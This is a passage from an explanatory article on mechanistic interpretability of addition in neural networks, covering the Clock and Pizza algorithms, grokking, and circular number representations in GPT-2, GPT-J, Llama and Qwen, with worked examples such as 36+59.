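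Larger or newer models also learn to group numbers by remainders that have little to do with decimal notation. In Llama-3-8B, a probe can recover a number's remainder after division by 3 almost perfectly ($\kappa$ of 99.8) but fails completely for 7. In DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, probing also works fairly well for 7 (84.4) and 9 (92.0). A helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 has no component with period 3, 7 or 9, so these remainders are probably part of the structure that the formula leaves out.

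Training on addition can also produce the circles, but only under certain conditions. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums of numbers up to nine digits long, split into three-digit tokens, the last-digit groups were nearly perfect. With this split, each output token is a sum that wraps round at 1,000, $c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$, where $\gamma_i$ is the carry from the token to its right. A circle suits this kind of sum because it also wraps round. When every number and every answer fitted into one token, no sum had to wrap round, and the groups stayed near chance.

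Training on sums like 36+59 alone would therefore not have given Llama 3 its circles. They more likely come from ordinary text containing numbers, or from sums of longer numbers. The circles seem to help with arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues trained two of their text models on six- and nine-digit addition, the one previously trained on unaltered text learned much faster than the one trained on text whose numbers had been replaced at random.

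## Modular addition in small transformers

The last digit of 36+59 is the remainder that 6+9 leaves after division by 10. Modular addition is this operation with any fixed number $p$, called the modulus, in place of 10:

$$c = (a+b) \bmod p, \qquad a, b \in \{0, 1, \dots, p-1\}.$$

A twelve-hour clock does it with $p=12$, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1.

Interpretability researchers often train tiny networks on just addition modulo $p$. The task has only $p^2$ pairs of inputs (12,769 for $p=113$), so they can train a network on some of the pairs and test it on all the others. A one-layer network is also small enough that a person can hope to account for nearly everything in it. In 2022, researchers noticed the puzzling fact that small transformers trained on this task often memorise their training examples first and only much later, quite suddenly, start getting new ones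 right.

### The Clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the method that such a network learns. The method, now called the Clock algorithm, has four steps.

1. The embedding places $a$ and $b$ on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, a number $n$ has the coordinates $\cos(w_k n)$ and $\sin(w_k n)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. Neighbouring numbers are $k/p$ of a turn apart.
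2. Attention and the MLP combine the two angles. If $u$ is the angle of $a$ and $v$ the angle of $b$, then $a+b$ has the angle $u+v = w_k(a+b)$, and its coordinates follow from the identities
$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\cos v - \sin u\sin v,$$
$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u\cos v + \cos u\sin v.$$
3. The output weights compare the result with the angle of each candidate answer $c$:
$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$
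4. The logit of $c$ is the sum of these values over the frequencies, each with a positive weight $\alpha_k$:
$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The right answer always scores highest. A cosine never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here the angle is $k(a+b-c)/p$ turns. If $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, so every cosine equals 1 and the sum is as large as it can be. If $c$ is wrong, $a+b-c$ is not a multiple of $p$. When $p$ is prime and $k$ lies between 1 and $p-1$, $k(a+b-c)$ isn't a multiple of $p$ either, so every cosine falls short of 1. (When $p$ is not prime, the argument needs at least one frequency that has no common factor with $p$.)

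Take 6+9 with $p=10$ and $k=1$. The 6 is at 216°, with coordinates (−0.809, −0.588), and the 9 is at 324°, with coordinates (0.809, −0.588). The identities give a cosine of −0.654 − 0.346 = −1 and a sine of −0.476 + 0.476 = 0. That is the point at 180°, where the 5 is. The candidates then score as follows, with a second circle of frequency 3 added:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
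| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.81 | −0.31 | 0.50 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 or 8 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1 or 9 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

One circle is enough to give 5 the highest score, but only by 0.19. A second circle increases the lead to 1.5, because a wrong answer that is close on one circle is further off on the other. The effect is larger for a larger modulus. With $p=113$ and only the frequency $k=1$, the number next to the right answer scores 0.998 out of a possible 1. With equal weights on the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their network, it scores about −2 out of a possible 5.

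### The evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. The prompts had the form "a b =" with $p=113$, and the training set contained 30% of the pairs.

A Fourier transform of the embedding matrix showed only six frequencies with notable strength, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The same five appeared in the matrix that maps the neurons to the logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduced that matrix with an error under 0.55% of its size. If the network uses the Clock algorithm, the neurons' activations along those ten directions should follow $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. They did, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

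The ablations support the same conclusion. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits significantly raised the loss (the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability), while removing all the others lowered it by 70%. When the researchers deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73). The increases in loss are stronger evidence than the 70% reduction, because the intact network's loss was already about 0.00000024 and reducing it makes no practical difference to its answers.

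The evidence on how the network multiplies is weaker. Nanda and colleagues fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well with products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. This shows that the products are present, but not how neurons that only cut off negative values produce them.

### From memorising to generalising

The network got all its training sums right early on, but its accuracy on pairs left out of training stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

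Knowing the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They computed the loss with only the five key frequencies left in the logits, and the training loss with those five taken out. Training divided into three phases:

- Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised. Taking out the five frequencies made no difference, because it wasn't using them yet.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, the Clock circuit formed. Performance on the training sums came to depend on the five frequencies, although accuracy on new pairs hardly moved.
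- From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised solution disappeared and accuracy on new pairs shot up.

So the network had the general method well before its test results improved. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all parameters during training, pushed the network to drop the memorised answers because the Clock circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Without weight decay or some similar restraint, these networks did not grok. With enough training pairs, the training and test losses fell together.

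The frequencies a network learns seem to depend on chance. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed networks with a single layer of neurons and no attention. They proved that several frequencies compete inside each neuron during training. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others, until it is the only one left.

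### The Pizza algorithm

Step 2 of the Clock algorithm multiplies a value that depends on $a$ by a value that depends on $b$. Attention can do this because the weights it computes from one token scale what it copies from another. To see what happens when attention can't multiply, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained ordinary one-layer transformers with $p=59$ and others whose attention weights were held constant, so that the attention layer could only add. Both kinds learned to represent numbers on circles and solved the task, but the constant-attention networks used a different method, which the researchers named the Pizza algorithm.

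It starts by averaging the two points on the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right].$$

The midpoint lies inside the circle, at half the angle of the sum or directly opposite. All pairs with the same answer therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The MLP then doubles the angle, which brings both ends of a line to the same place. This only takes absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and a pair of ordinary neurons can compute an absolute value. The resulting score is

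$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_k \left|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Apart from the weights, this score differs from the Clock score only in the factor in front, which depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. With digits and $k=1$, the midpoint of 6 and 9 is at 270°, 0.59 from the centre, and the midpoint of 2 and 3 is at 90°, 0.95 from the centre. Doubling either angle gives 180°, the position of 5. But 0 and 5 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle to double. The midpoint of 1 and 6 is also the centre, although their answer is 7 rather than 5.

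When the modulus is odd, no two numbers lie exactly opposite each other on a circle, but nearly opposite pairs give a weak signal. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors occurred at particular values of $a-b$. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the ordinary transformer reached 100% with the same number.

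### Telling the two apart

One test, distance irrelevance, uses the factor in front. Let $L_{i,j}$ be the logit of the right answer to $i+j$. Then

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\text{std}(L_{i,i+d})}{\text{std}(L_{i,j})},$$

where the top line averages, over every difference $d$, the spread among pairs with that difference, and the bottom line is the spread among all pairs. If the difference between the inputs largely fixes the logit, as in Pizza, $q$ is low. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

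The other test compares how the logits respond to small changes in $E_a$ and in $E_b$. Pizza adds the two vectors first, so the same small change to either has the same effect. Clock multiplies them, so the effects generally differ. The similarity between the two responses was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the ordinary one.

How well a formula fits the logits is a poorer guide to which algorithm a network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that Clock's waves explain 81% of the variance in artificially generated Pizza logits, and that Pizza's waves explain just as much of the variance in Clock logits.

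Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers whose attention weights were partly constant. Networks with mostly constant attention learned Pizza, and those with mostly ordinary attention learned Clock. The boundary between the two was fairly sharp and moved as they widened the network. These results cover only the networks that formed circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% of those with four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the paper does not determine how those networks add.

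### How neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input and showed that it doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal et al., 2024) explains how it does so, again in transformers with constant attention and $p=59$.

Nearly every neuron worked with one main frequency, and its output weights were shifted by twice the angle of its input weights. In effect, a neuron that fires most strongly for midpoints in one direction gives most support to the answer at double that angle. For 6+9, whose midpoint is at 270°, a neuron tuned to 270° supports 5. Neurons tuned to 240° and 300° also fire, a little less, and support answers on either side of 5. Their errors cancel. With infinitely many neurons spread evenly around the circle, the sum of their contributions becomes an integral with an exact solution:

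$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Here $\phi$ is a neuron's angle and ReLU is the function that turns negative values into zero. A real MLP has 512 neurons, and each one acts as a rectangle in an estimate of the area under the curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, this estimate differed from the true integral by 3% to 5%.

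They then trained 150 more networks from other random starting points. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Among those 100, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. Numerical integration is therefore the usual solution, though a sizeable minority of networks match it less well. He and colleagues found the same doubled angles in their networks, and describe the cancelling as a majority vote among noisy neurons.

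Although the networks averaged their inputs as Pizza does, the Clock formula explained their logits better than the Pizza formula did ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86). Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second component in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This component adds a term proportional to $-\cos(w_k(a-b))\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which supports the right answer when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on the circle. Zhong and colleagues had also seen circles with this doubled frequency but judged that they contributed little to the final predictions.

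### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

If networks can start like Pizza and finish like Clock, the two may not be separate algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one scheme based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that when the modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor, the remainders after division by each factor determine the answer, just as the circles for 2 and 5 determine a last digit.

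A prime modulus has no such factors, but a circle can still nearly repeat after a few steps. With a modulus of 66, a circle of frequency 11 repeats exactly every 6 numbers, so a neuron on that circle responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on. With a modulus of 67, six steps fall 5.4° short of a full turn, so the neuron responds almost identically to 0, 6 and 12, but the responses drift apart further along. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of near-equivalent numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to one approximate coset, and the correct answer is where the cosets from different frequencies overlap.

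This leads to a prediction about how many circles a network needs. They prove that, for a modulus $n$ and $m$ randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n=113$, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4 ($\rho=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$). A modulus ten times larger needs only six. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with one layer of neurons and no trainable embedding instead learned every possible frequency, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

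The scheme deliberately leaves open how the network combines the two inputs, so it covers both Clock and Pizza, which differ on that step. McCracken and colleagues initially expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus is composite. The networks did prefer frequencies that divide the modulus, but they often learned only one of these, along with frequencies that don't divide it.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that the Clock representation "does not occur naturally in practice". They trained 703 networks of each of four designs with $p=59$ and looked at the inputs to the first layer of neurons. In transformers with ordinary and with constant attention, these inputs formed nearly the same filled disc, the shape produced by averaging two points on a circle. The original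 Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published also showed the disc. Only networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, formed a torus instead.

This is strong evidence about what enters the neurons, but it is less decisive about the Clock algorithm as a whole, because the networks that Yip and colleagues studied also average their inputs and still produce logits close to the Clock formula. Those networks implement the Clock if the name refers to the final logits, but not if it refers to the intermediate step.

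### What carries over to large language models

The small networks suggest a precise hypothesis for larger ones, that numbers lie on circles, that each neuron specialises in one period, and that several circles together separate the right answer from the wrong ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark found signs of Clock-like addition in GPT-J and Llama. But a large model could place numbers on the same circles and still combine them differently, as the dispute over Clock and Pizza shows even for a single layer.

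Ordinary addition also has no modulus. A network trained with $p=10$ never has to distinguish 95 from 5, but a language model does, so it needs more than circles with short periods. The periods have a different origin too. They vary from one small network to the next, while unrelated language models share the periods 2, 5 and 10.

Findings about modular addition don't automatically hold for other modular operations. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports different Fourier patterns for multiplication than for addition, and notes that some operations have no known formula to compare the network with.

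Grokking is even harder to transfer to language models. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same few thousand sums 40,000 times, while most language models train on each text about once, and their data is far more varied. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) argues that grokking has to be defined differently for such models. Something similar may still occur in them. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found that models with 35 to 130 million parameters first mastered grammar test items resembling their training text and only later the rest, though neither paper's result concerns arithmetic.

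Language models may not add the way small transformers do, even when the task is modular. The clearest example is Llama-3.1-8B, which represents months on a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that the model adds months with the same base-10 features and neurons it uses for numbers, rather than on that circle, and converts the sum to a position in the twelve-month cycle in its late layers. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 8+6=14 and then converts 14 to February.

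## Adding with circular representations in general-purpose models

Circles with short periods give a model only the last digit of 36+59. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2 XL computes the rest of the answer. They first fine-tuned the model because it can hardly add as it stands (Baeumel and colleagues measured 8% accuracy on small sums). Fine-tuning continued its training on about 27,000 additions of numbers up to 260, phrased in five ways. The fine-tuned model got 99.74% of held-out sums right.

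### Rough size and exact remainder

Their running example is "Put together 15 and 93", with the answer 108. When they applied the logit lens to each layer, the top-scoring number between layers 20 and 30 was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer, so the model seems to approximate the sum before refining it in later layers.

Next, they applied the final scoring step to the output of each attention block and each MLP separately, which shows how much each one contributes to the score of every number token from 0 to 520. Some blocks raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of all numbers with the right remainder, however far they were from 108. For instance, the MLP in layer 33 gave higher scores to even numbers, and the attention block in layer 40 gave higher scores to numbers that leave the same remainders as 108 when divided by 5 and 10.

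In the Fourier transforms of these score curves, long waves favour numbers in a broad region of the number line, and short waves favour numbers that share a remainder. Strong short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with period 2.5 repeats on whole numbers every 5, so it also carries the remainder after division by 5. Both long and short waves were strong in MLP outputs, but only short waves were strong in attention outputs. In the example, the five strongest waves in the final scores were enough to put the peak at 108.

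To test whether the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the blocks' outputs. They set the boundary between short and long waves at a period of just over 10, so the last-digit waves count as short. The table shows the model's accuracy after filtering. Without a filter, it was 99.7%.

| Waves removed | From attention and MLPs | From attention only | From MLPs only |
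|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 5.9% | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| Short | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

Without the MLPs' long waves, the wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without attention's short waves, they were off by less than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly performs the modular additions. The evidence is strong for the MLPs' role but weaker for attention's, because the MLPs evidently supply short waves too. Removing only attention's short waves leaves accuracy at 78.4%, and removing the MLPs' as well lowers it to 27.1%. The filter also can't distinguish a head that computes the last digit from one that copies it from an earlier MLP.

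Pre-training on ordinary text contributes the short-period features. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on the same sums from a random starting point, it reached 94.44% accuracy, and all its answers were within 2 of the right one. Neither its number embeddings nor its scores had peaks at short periods. It had learned to estimate the size of the sum but not to find the exact remainder. The much smaller GPT-2 small reached only 53.95% from scratch. When the researchers gave it fixed number embeddings from the pre-trained model, it reached 100% in each of five runs. These results fit Fu and colleagues' later finding that training on sums with single-token answers doesn't produce last-digit groups by itself.

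Zhou and colleagues also looked for signs of the same method in models they had not fine-tuned. With four solved examples in the prompt, 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, as were 73% of those from Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, and all of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had no access to the internals of the two OpenAI models, and errors alone don't establish which method a model used, since forgetting to carry a 1 into the tens column also produces an answer that is off by 10.

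### The addition circuit in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose helix formula describes a number as a line plus four circles, also traced how GPT-J gets from the helices of $a$ and $b$ to the answer. They write helix($a+b$) for the same nine-value formula applied to the sum. At some layers, patching in helix($a+b$) at the "=" position restored more of the answer than 27 principal components of the real vectors did. They propose that GPT-J adds the angles, as in the Clock algorithm of the small transformers, using these parts:

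| Part | Layers | Role at the "=" position |
|---|---|---|
| 11 attention heads | 9–14, two of them later | Copy the helices of a and b from the operands |
| 4 attention heads | 15–18 | Pass on a mixture of a, b and a+b |
| MLPs | 14–18 | Turn the helices of a and b into helix(a+b) |
| MLPs | 19–27 | Turn helix(a+b) into logits |
| 5 attention heads | 24–26, one of them earlier | Add helix(a+b) directly to the logits |

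Attention contributes through very few heads. Patching 17 of the model's 448 heads gave 80% of the effect of patching all of them, and the researchers kept 20 for the analysis. To sort these, they compared each head's total effect (TE) with its direct effect on the logits (DE). A head that only delivers operands should have little direct effect, and the helices of $a$ and $b$ alone should describe its output well. Their score for such a head multiplies the two criteria:

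$$c_{a,b} = \left(1 - \frac{DE}{TE}\right)\frac{\text{helix}(a,b)}{\text{helix}(a,b,a+b)}.$$

The second fraction compares how much of the head's effect survives when the researchers replace its output with the helices of $a$ and $b$ alone, and how much survives when they also include the helix of $a+b$. They then tested the sorting by replacing each head's output with the helix for its type and letting it act only along the route for that type, which kept almost 80% of the effect of the 20 heads' real outputs. The five late heads in the table take their input from earlier MLPs, so GPT-J does contain heads that deliver a finished result, as the attention blocks in Zhou and colleagues' model may do.

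MLPs matter more than attention heads. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs gave 95% of the effect of patching all of them. From layer 14 to 18, helix($a+b$) fits the MLP outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect runs through later components. From layer 19 on, the fit gets worse and more of their effect on the logits is direct.

To find out what the MLPs take in, Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at single neurons. They kept the 4,587 most influential ones, about 1% of the total, and set all the others to their averages. The model still got 80% of prompts right. For each of these neurons they modelled the input, before the nonlinear function acts on it, as

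$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[ c_t\, t + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} c_{T,t} \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{T,t})\right) \right],$$

where the $c$ and $d$ are numbers fitted to that neuron. Running the model on these fitted inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. The terms in $a$ and $b$ are larger in layers 14 to 18, and the terms in $a+b$ are larger from layer 19 on, which agrees with the split between building the sum and reading it out.

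Adding two angles with the Clock's identities requires products such as $\cos u \cos v$, but Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they could not isolate this multiplication in the model. They show that the model represents $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ as helices. A different operation, such as the averaging and doubling of the Pizza algorithm, could turn the first two helices into the third. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where helix($a+b$) accounts for less of the effect at the last position. They suspect that Llama also uses other methods, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design.

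### 36+59 on every circle

The result has to match the following sums, whatever the neurons do in between. The GPT-J formula does not include the circles with periods 20 and 50, but researchers have found them in Llama.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of angles | Without full turns | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° | 0° | Divisible by 5 |
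| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 20 | 288° | 342° | 630° | 270° | Remainder 15 after division by 20 |
| 50 | 259.2° | 64.8° | 324° | 324° | Remainder 45 after division by 50 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 342° | Remainder 95 after division by 100 |

On the line, 36 and 59 add to 95. The steps are independent, and none of them carries a 1. The angle on the largest circle already includes the carry from 6+9, because the ones digits of 36 and 59 are part of their angles there.

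The model then has to combine the circles to choose a token. Suppose each of GPT-J's four periods $T$ adds $\cos(2\pi(95-c)/T)$ to the score of candidate $c$. A real model weights the periods unequally, but equal weights are enough to show the pattern.

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 85 or 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
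| 45 or 145 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 93 or 97 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 94 or 96 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The small circles give the immediate neighbours of 95 low scores. The highest-scoring alternatives are 85 and 105, because only the largest circle lowers their scores, and only slightly. The circles can't separate 95 from 195 at all, so the model has to use the line for that.

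When GPT-J gave a wrong answer, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether failed carrying could be the cause. If it were, the answers that are 10 too low should come mostly from sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more. They found no significant difference between these errors and the others. Failed carrying is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though a test without a significant result can't exclude a small contribution. They attribute the errors to the final scores, in which period 10 is most often the strongest wave. The scores also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, so the candidate that is 10 too low tends to score higher than the one that is 10 too high.

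### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026) gives more direct evidence of an internal sum. It studies Llama-3.1-8B, where the GPT-J account was weakest, and compares plain additions with questions about months, weekdays and hours on the 24-hour clock. Llama answers every month question correctly when the answer falls in the same year, but only 55% when it goes past December. This is evidence against the model moving round a circle of twelve months, which would make "four months after November" no harder than "four months after January".

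The researchers located the sum with distributed alignment search. This method looks for a few directions in the residual stream that hold one variable, such as the starting month. Swapping only the coordinates along those directions between two prompts should act like swapping the variable itself. For example, moving the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

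At the last position, just before the MLP of layer 18 (counting from 0), this swap worked for the starting month in 93% of cases and for the number of months in 97%. Right after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer began to work. The pattern was the same for weekdays and hours. For plain addition, the answer also appeared after this MLP, but the operands were harder to separate before it, with success rates just above 60%. Probes at the last position did not reliably detect a circle of months until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the inputs.

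The researchers then patched between the two kinds of prompt. They put the internal result of "6+8=" into a month question, expecting February. At layer 18, such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks. For months, they did so about as often as Llama answers comparable questions correctly without patching. In the other direction, the researchers put the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, and the model answered 14. Patches from month questions produced the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. Month questions with the sums 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although the answer to both is September.

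Circles with periods up to 100 would allow the answers that are 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, as with 95 and 195 above. The researchers suggest a related explanation, that Llama never has to represent hundreds when reasoning about months because the sums are so small.

Llama sometimes finds the right sum but still gives the wrong answer. Finding the month twenty months after October, for example, requires computing 10+20=30 and then converting 30 to June. For month questions that Llama got wrong, patching its activations into an addition prompt revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions. The failure therefore often comes in converting the number to a month, a step the study does not analyse. Llama also performs poorly when asked directly for a sum modulo 12.

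The results for weekdays are less consistent. The sums come out 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1, but another experiment worked best with Saturday as day 0. The researchers write that they do not claim to understand how Llama numbers the days.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Because layer 18 seemed to do the adding, the researchers looked for the neurons responsible. They measured how much of each neuron's output vector $d$ lies in the directions $R$ that hold the answer:

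$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R\,d \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

They chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, which left 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons. These 28 included all but one of the neurons that passed the same threshold for months, weekdays or hours.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron in the period-10 group responds the same way to sums that differ by 10, and its output vector lies along the directions of the $T=10$ circle. To test the neurons' importance, the researchers ran the model with only these neurons active in the layer's MLP, with them set to zero, and with the signs of their activations reversed. For months, weekdays and hours, the table includes only questions that add at most one full cycle.

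| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |

When only the 28 neurons remained, most of the new errors in addition came from sums of two large numbers. The threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods, which would help represent size. These neurons also don't explain every correct answer, since accuracy dropped to 24.1% and not to zero.

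Llama's neurons differ from GPT-J's in a way that bears on the missing multiplication. Each has two sets of input weights, $g$ and $u$, and the MLP multiplies the two resulting values:

$$\text{activation} = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h).$$

Here $h$ is the incoming vector and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. One neuron in the period-5 group has a large first value when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and a large second value when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Its activation is therefore the product of a term that depends on the starting hour and a term that depends on the number of hours to add, and the Clock's identities need products of this kind. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons split their inputs in this way. In plain addition none did, and both values depended on both operands. The study also doesn't show that the products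 add up to the Clock's identities.

The researchers do show how the neurons in a group combine. For "four hours after 18:00", the output vectors of the period-5 neurons, each scaled by its neuron's activation, add up to a vector near 144°, which is the position of 22 on the period-5 circle. The sum can point there even if no single neuron's output vector does.

The group with period 2 has two neurons. One responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other responds when two even numbers make an even sum. Setting only these two neurons to zero at the last position moved probability from the right answer to the adjacent numbers, which have the wrong parity. This agrees with the idea that small circles separate nearby numbers.

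The steering experiments are less convincing. The researchers trained probes to find the sines and cosines of the sum in plain additions, then used the probes' directions to set the sum to a chosen value in a month question. On average the answer moved to the chosen month, but only when they made the circles ten times larger than the model's own. Results varied between single prompts: the method worked for "seven months after January" but mostly failed for "three months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. An effect at ten times the natural strength shows that later layers respond to these directions, but not that the normal signal is enough to determine the answer. The ablations and the patching between tasks don't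 have this problem, so they are stronger evidence.

### When the model writes one digit at a time

All the models so far produce the whole answer as one token. *The Shape of Addition* studies Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which must write each digit as a separate token. The researchers gave it 10,000 problems, each adding three 10-digit numbers, and examined the final layer's vector at a digit in the middle of the answer.

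These vectors form ten clusters, one around the output vector of each digit. Within a cluster, they separate into strands according to the carry from the right, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Columns with the same digit sum form a path that runs through several clusters. For example, if the digits in a column add to 1, the path goes from the digit 1 (no carry) to 2 (a carry of 1) and 3 (a carry of 2). Wrong answers mostly lie in the gaps between clusters, where the vector is partway between two carries.

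The researchers explain the gaps by proposing that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. They define a "carry potential" for each column,

$$\Phi = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_j}{10^j},$$

where $r_j$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right. The true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. In the tens column of 36+59, $\Phi$ is 15/10 = 1.5, so the carry is 1. If the model's estimate of $\Phi$ contains random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, it goes wrong whenever the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. With $\delta$ for the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point, the probability of that is

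$$P(\text{error}) = Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. Fitted to Qwen's off-by-one errors, this curve gives $\sigma \approx 0.05$ and an $R^2$ of 0.80. The errors pile up where $\Phi$ is close to a whole number and nearly vanish halfway between.

With the same noise in two-digit sums, 36+59 would be very safe, because 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest threshold. In 36+63, $\Phi$ is 0.9 and the predicted error rate is about 2%. In 36+64 it is exactly 1, and the prediction is a coin toss. (The noise comes from much longer sums, so these figures only illustrate the formula.)

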